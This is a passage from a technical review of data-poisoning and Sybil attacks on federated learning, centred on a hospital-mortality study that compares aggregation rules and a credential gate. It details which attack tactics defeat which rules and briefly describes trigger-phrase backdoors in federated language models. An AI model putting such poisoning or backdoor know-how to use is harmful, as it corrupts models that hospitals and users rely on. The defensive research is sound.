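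The prices are assumptions, but the gap between them is plausible. The cost also depends on the number of honest participants. An attacker would need 111 million fakes to make up 10% of a system with a billion honest phones, but only five to make up a third of a system with ten honest hospitals, if registration is open. Shares of 20% to 50% are therefore implausible for a large phone network but easy to reach in a small open project, where nothing limits the attacker to 48%.

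### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. ResNet-18, the largest network in FLPoison, has about 11 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the 1.2 billion in the open-enrolment language model of 2025. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presented a benchmark of attacks and defences that also covers language models, but FLPoison, published two years later, tested only image classifiers. The transformer in Li and colleagues' study also classified images, though its architecture is related to that of language models.

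The rankings may not carry over to fine-tuning, in which participants adapt an existing language model to their own text. The A Little Is Enough attack keeps malicious updates within the range of variation between honest ones, and that variation depends on the model, the data and the batch size. When Li and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 2,500 images, several rules resisted the attack better, although only ClippedClustering reached acceptable accuracy. A team fine-tuning a language model would need to measure the variation in its own updates before relying on a rule's rank on CIFAR-10. It would also need to test more than accuracy on ten classes, since a poisoned language model could answer ordinary questions correctly and still give the attacker's chosen response to a particular phrase.

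## A test on hospital records that varies both Sybil numbers and tactics

Tertulino and colleagues varied both the number of attackers and their tactic, using a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. Most comparisons of aggregation rules vary the tactic but keep the number fixed, or vary the number for only a few rules. They tested six aggregation rules and an *identity gate*, which accepts updates only from hospitals that hold a credential.

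### Ten simulated hospitals

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a database that researchers can apply to use. Tertulino and colleagues took all 546,028 adult admissions, of which 11,801 (2.2%) ended in death, and divided them at random into deliberately unequal shares among ten simulated hospitals. In one of the divisions, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5% across hospitals.

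The model is a small neural network with 4,225 parameters. It uses seven facts about each admission: the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, the first unit that treated them, and the numbers of recorded diagnoses and procedures. Each hospital keeps a fifth of its admissions for testing, and all ten hospitals take part in every round. In the attack experiments, training lasts 50 rounds and the Sybils join at round 10. The reported score is for the last model, not the best one.

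The ten hospitals faced 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants. The Sybils used three tactics:

- *Identical* Sybils all send the same list of random numbers in place of a trained model.
- *Noisy* Sybils start from a shared list of random numbers, but each adds random noise of its own. The shared numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and that of the noise, $\sigma$, is 0.1, 0.3 or 1.
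- *Label-flipping* Sybils train the current model on 5,000 of an honest hospital's records, with deaths marked as survivals and survivals as deaths.

An attacker can send random numbers without any data, but label flipping requires real patient records or very similar data. With only two possible outcomes, flipping every label is in effect an untargeted attack.

Tertulino and colleagues did not test every combination of tactic, Sybil number and rule. They tested label flipping against all the rules with five and ten Sybils, against only the gate with 15, and not at all with two. They tested the two lower noise levels only with ten Sybils, and only against the median, Krum and FoolsGold. Most results for identical Sybils and for the highest noise level are averages over five seeds, while those for label flipping, lower noise levels and norm clipping are averages over three.

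### AUC

Accuracy is a poor measure here, since predicting survival for everyone would score 98%. One model trained for 100 rounds without an attack identified 1,839 of the 2,360 deaths in the test set and raised 17,906 false alarms among 106,850 survivors. This model is far more informative than predicting survival for everyone, but its accuracy works out to only 83%.

Tertulino and colleagues therefore mainly report the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of deaths a model correctly predicts against the share of survivors it wrongly predicts will die, as the threshold for predicting death changes. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition, here dying in hospital, scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

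Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. The patient who died has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one who died and one who survived, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Random scores give about 0.5, and so does giving every patient the same score. Below 0.5, the model tends to rank survivors as more likely to die than patients who died. Reversing all of a model's scores turns an AUC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so a model with an AUC of 0.1 separates the two groups as well as one with an AUC of 0.9, but ranks them in the wrong order.

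Federated averaging reached about 0.87 without an attack. Models that each hospital trained only on its own records averaged 0.852 on the same test set, which can serve as the minimum for judging the rules.

### Norm clipping

*Norm clipping*, like the Norm Bound defence that PoisonedFL defeated, limits the length, or norm, of each update and then takes the usual average. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that participant $i$ wants to make to the model and $M$ is the greatest length the server allows, the server replaces the change with

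$$\Delta_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1, \; \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M \right)}$$

A change shorter than $M$ stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $M$.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested the method against attackers who enlarge a poisoned update until it outweighs everyone else's. A digit recogniser was trained with 30 participants per round, one of whom tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

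A fixed limit is therefore hard to choose. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* proves that it also breaks the guarantees of robust rules. If every honest participant sends the same update of length 3, the honest variance is zero, so a robust rule must return that update exactly. A server with a limit of 2 shortens the update first, so it returns a different one.

Tertulino and colleagues set the limit in each round to the median length of the updates received. Li and colleagues also used a median, partly because earlier work had found that it suited many federated tasks without tuning. But the median reflects the length of honest updates only while honest participants are a majority, or close to one.

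For example, the identical Sybils each send a list of 4,225 random numbers, whose length (Euclidean norm) is about 65, far more than an honest update's. With ten Sybils and ten hospitals, the two middle lengths are the longest honest one and the shortest Sybil one. The code takes the lower as the median, so the server shrinks every Sybil update to an honest length, and the AUC was 0.880. With 15 Sybils, the median is a Sybil's length, so clipping leaves the Sybils' updates almost unchanged, and the AUC fell to 0.435.

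Label-flipping Sybils train normally and send updates of normal length, so clipping does little to stop them, however many there are. With five Sybils, the AUC under clipping was 0.737, about the same as the 0.741 under plain averaging, and with ten it was 0.202. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that clipping is also weak against an attacker who scales a poisoned update to exactly the permitted length. One such attacker was enough to defeat any clipping limit loose enough to keep the model useful.

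### Five Sybils

Two identical Sybils lowered the AUC of plain averaging to 0.826, and five lowered it to 0.568. The next table gives the AUC of the four remaining rules with five Sybils. "Held" means that Tertulino and colleagues found no effect from the attack.

| Rule | Identical | Noisy, $\sigma = 1$ | Label flipping | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.892 | held | 0.883 | about 0.88 |
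| Trimmed mean | held | held | 0.879 | about 0.88 |
| Krum | held | held | 0.889 | about 0.89 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.464 | 0.893 | 0.464 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all stayed well above the 0.852 that hospitals reach alone. They also did slightly better than unattacked plain averaging, which kept training past its best point and got worse in some runs. All three rules depend on an honest majority, which they had here with ten hospitals and five Sybils. At that ratio, it makes little difference to these rules whether the Sybils resemble each other.

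Identical Sybils fit FoolsGold's assumption perfectly. Their histories have a similarity of 1, so FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack. Label-flipping Sybils fit it well enough, since they all start from the same model and learn the same wrong labels.

The noisy Sybils don't fit. The expected cosine similarity of two of them is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

which is 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 1. The honest hospitals were all learning to predict the same thing and resembled each other more than that, so FoolsGold penalised them instead. At round 10, the five Sybils had about a third of the total weight, roughly what equal treatment would give them. By round 26 they had all of it.

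Under FoolsGold's formula, a modest difference in similarity can have this effect. If each hospital has a similarity of 0.8 to its closest match and each Sybil 0.5, one minus the similarity is 0.2 for a hospital and 0.5 for a Sybil. Rescaling raises these values to 0.4 and 1, and the logit step then leaves the hospital with less than a tenth of the Sybil's weight. At a similarity of 0.82, the hospital would get no weight. Without Sybils, the rescaling cancels the penalty, and FoolsGold's AUC was 0.889.

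The takeover probably also accelerated itself. Once noise has damaged the shared model, the honest hospitals all send updates that would repair the same damage, so their updates become even more alike.

Tertulino and colleagues left feature weighting out of FoolsGold, but it would not have exposed these Sybils. Fung and colleagues' Sybils disguised themselves by changing unimportant weights, whereas the noise here is spread evenly over all the weights, so two Sybils would have an expected similarity of about 0.5 whichever weights were selected. At most, feature weighting might have made the honest hospitals look less alike.

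As with the noisy version of PoisonedFL, it may matter more whether a Sybil's noise changes between rounds. Tertulino and colleagues' formula for the attack has one noise vector per Sybil and no index for the round, which suggests that each Sybil kept the same noise throughout. An attacker can do this with no extra effort, so the failure is realistic, but a test with fresh noise each round could have had a different result.

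### Ten Sybils

With ten Sybils, the attacker controls half of the participants. The noisy tactic now has results at all three levels.

| Rule | Identical | Noisy, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Noisy, $\sigma = 0.3$ | Noisy, $\sigma = 1$ | Label flipping | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | not run | not run | 0.790 | 0.191 | at most 0.191 |
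| Krum | 0.418 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.893 | failed | 0.892 | failed |

Every rule performed unacceptably in at least one test. The rules also ranked quite differently under label flipping than under the noisiest attack ($\sigma = 1$). FoolsGold kept an AUC of 0.892 against label flipping, while Krum's fell to 0.113. Under the noisiest attack, Krum reached 0.897 and FoolsGold failed.

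As in the DMTT experiments, Krum withstood a large share of attackers when their models were scattered. The models of two noisy Sybils are about 92 apart when $\sigma$ is 1, while the hospitals' models stay close together. Label-flipping Sybils form their own cluster, which with ten Sybils is as large as the honest one and was probably tighter. Each Sybil trained on only 5,000 records and the largest hospital on more than 80,000, so the Sybils' models would have moved less from the common starting point.

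Krum returns one participant's model unaltered, so if it chooses a Sybil, that Sybil's model becomes the aggregate. An AUC of 0.113 is what a model with an AUC of 0.887 would score with its predictions reversed. The Sybils had therefore trained a model that separated deaths from survivals well but ranked them in reverse. The median and the trimmed mean combine values from different participants, which made the reversal slightly less complete.

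FoolsGold gave the ten label-flipping Sybils less than 4% of the weight in every round. When 15 identical Sybils made up 60% of the participants, its AUC was still 0.888, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all failed.

### Why it helps the attacker to know the rule

Noise affects Krum and FoolsGold in opposite directions, so no single noise level defeated every rule.

With no noise, ten identical Sybils beat Krum by a small margin. With 20 participants, Krum's setting for the number of attackers can't exceed eight, so it scores each model on its ten nearest neighbours. For a Sybil, nine of these are copies at a distance of zero and the tenth is a distant hospital. A hospital also has nine fairly close neighbours and one distant one, but no two hospitals send exactly the same model, so the Sybil gets the better score. Even slight noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ removes this advantage, because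 it puts two Sybils about 9 apart, and Krum again chose honest models.

The median recovers only with much more noise. Suppose the hospitals all send values near 0 for some weight, and the Sybils' shared number is 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.1$, all ten Sybil values lie above the honest ones, so the middle of the 20 values falls at the edge between the two groups. With $\sigma = 1$, about three of the ten Sybil values will fall below 0, which moves the middle in among the honest values. This is why the median scored 0.792 at that noise level but 0.500 at the two lower levels.

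FoolsGold still detected the Sybils at the lower noise levels, where their expected similarity to one another is 0.99 ($\sigma = 0.1$) and 0.92 ($\sigma = 0.3$). It fails once the Sybils are less similar to one another than the hospitals are, and the hospitals' similarity presumably lay between 0.5 and 0.92.

An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum will therefore send identical vectors, and one who knows that it uses FoolsGold will add a lot of noise. A guess of $\sigma = 0.3$ would have failed against both, so keeping the rule secret has some value, though perhaps not for long. The server sends the new model to every participant in each round, so an attacker could try several noise levels and see which one does damage. An attacker with patient records can also flip labels without knowing the server's rule. At a Sybil share of 50%, label flipping defeated every rule in the comparison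 except FoolsGold.

### The identity gate

The gate is meant to stop the attacker from choosing the number of Sybils. It relies on *verifiable credentials*, a format for digital certificates standardized by W3C, the web standards body. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (2026) illustrates the roles with a university that issues a degree certificate, a graduate who holds it and an employer whose system checks it. In the hospital federation, a health authority might be the issuer and each hospital a holder. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on every computer of a shared ledger, checks the credentials.

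In each round of the full design, a hospital trains the model and computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of the result. It sends the hash to the contract, which records it only if the sender has a valid, unexpired credential that the issuer has not revoked. The hospital sends the model itself directly to the server. The server discards any model whose hash doesn't match one on the ledger, so nobody can register one model and send another. The training experiments used a simpler version, in which the issuer checks each credential and puts the hospital on a list.

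Let $A_t$ be the participants with a valid credential in round $t$, $x_i$ the update from participant $i$ and $F$ any aggregation rule. The new model is

$$w_{t+1} = F\left( \{ x_i : i \in A_t \} \right)$$

The gate controls admission by determining $A_t$ and does not affect $F$. The server still needs an aggregation rule to combine whatever the gate admits. When $A_t$ excludes every Sybil, the result is exactly what the ten hospitals would have produced without an attack.

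Tertulino and colleagues recorded 15,785 attempts by Sybils to submit a fingerprint during training, and the contract rejected all of them. With plain averaging behind the gate, the AUC was 0.873 at every share of identical Sybils up to 60%, compared with 0.874 without an attack. It was 0.870 with 15 noisy Sybils and 0.869 with 15 label-flipping Sybils. With the median behind the gate, the AUC was 0.893 against 5, 10 and 15 Sybils, including the numbers at which the median's AUC collapsed without the gate.

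The gate rejects Sybils without reading their updates, so changing their tactic would produce the same model. Tertulino and colleagues say that this outcome holds by construction and that the experiment confirms only that the software works. These figures are therefore a different kind of evidence from the results for the aggregation rules, whose accuracy was not consistent. The difference between 0.873 and 0.893 comes from the aggregation rule used behind the gate. Plain averaging drifted in later rounds, and stopping at the best point on a validation set raised its attack-free AUC to 0.889.

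### Hospitals that turn malicious

A credential confirms a participant's identity but doesn't control what the participant sends, so Tertulino and colleagues ran a test without Sybils. In it, the largest one or two of the ten credentialed hospitals flipped the labels in their own records from round 10 on. Each result is an average over three seeds.

| Behind the gate | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
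|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

Under plain averaging, the AUC varied widely between runs, which the mean scores don't show. With one malicious hospital, it was 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs and 0.480 in the third. With two, it was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Plain averaging gives the largest hospitals the most weight, so a large malicious hospital has extra influence even if it reports its number of records honestly.

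The median was unaffected because it takes one value per weight from every participant, whatever the size of its dataset, and two malicious hospitals out of ten are a small minority. The gate keeps out the Sybils that would otherwise form a majority, and the median withstands the few attackers who get in. Tertulino and colleagues recommend using both by default, and plain averaging only where every credentialed hospital is trustworthy.

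They did not test Krum or FoolsGold behind the gate. FoolsGold would be an odd choice there because it performs worst against a lone attacker, such as a single malicious hospital.

### The issuer

The gate's effectiveness depends on the issuer. If the issuer accepts forged paperwork for ten hospitals that don't exist, the gate admits ten Sybils, which make up the same 50% share at which label flipping reduced the median's AUC to 0.186. With three fictitious hospitals, the median would probably still work. The issuer can therefore make some mistakes, but it must keep the number of false admissions well below the number of real hospitals.

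This is plausible for hospitals, which need licences to operate and are few enough for someone to check by hand. It is much less plausible for phones or for a project that anyone on the internet can join. In those cases, the gate would either exclude most of the intended participants or require an issuer that gives credentials to strangers, and the issuer would then face Douceur's problem.

The ledger makes every authorisation public, so members can find out later who admitted whom, but it doesn't make the issuer more careful. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates, checked by whoever runs the server, would exclude Sybils just as well and more cheaply. The ledger adds a record that the operator can't quietly change. The ledger's checks took about 1% of training time on a local machine. The researchers estimate the fees for a round with ten hospitals at $28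 on the main Ethereum network, or about 14 cents on a *rollup*, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

### How far the results reach

Tertulino and colleagues designed the gate, so this is another comparison run by the inventors of one of the methods tested. Evidence of bias against the rival methods is mixed. The trimmed mean and Krum were given the true number of Sybils, as far as the rules allowed, which makes them look better than they should in the results with five Sybils. The median doesn't need that number, so its result is more useful. FoolsGold, however, ran without one of its parts.

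The ten simulated hospitals are also more alike than real ones would be. All their records come from one institution, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*), whereas real hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record diagnoses. Each simulated hospital also balanced its training data by adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome, which removed much of the difference in death rates created by the unequal division of the records.

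Similar honest updates help the median and Krum but hurt FoolsGold. The median's AUC of 0.893 without an attack suggests that the conditions were mild, since the same rule did badly on Li and colleagues' heterogeneous photographs even without attackers. A federation of real hospitals could narrow the gap between the rules or reverse their order at five Sybils.

The model is also very small, even compared with the image classifiers in the benchmarks. Three to five seeds are enough to show that the collapses are real, but the differences between the median, the trimmed mean and Krum at five Sybils are too small to rank them.

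The test's largest gap is its lack of sophisticated attacks. Sending a list of random numbers with a length of 65 is very crude, and flipping labels is not much subtler. None of the attacks was optimised against the aggregation rule in use, apart from the choice of noise level. PoisonedFL, whose Sybils also need no data, defeated the median on CIFAR-10 with half the share of Sybils that the median withstood here. The success of the three robust rules against five Sybils is therefore good evidence that they resist these three tactics, but only weak evidence that they would resist a determined attacker.

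The study also includes no backdoors. Stronger attacks by Sybils would make no difference to the gate as long as the issuer issues credentials correctly. If a credentialed hospital used such attacks, however, they could greatly affect the median behind the gate. The malicious hospitals in the test flipped all their labels and declared the true size of their datasets. Tertulino and colleagues did not test hospitals that conspire, aim for particular errors or exaggerate their dataset size.
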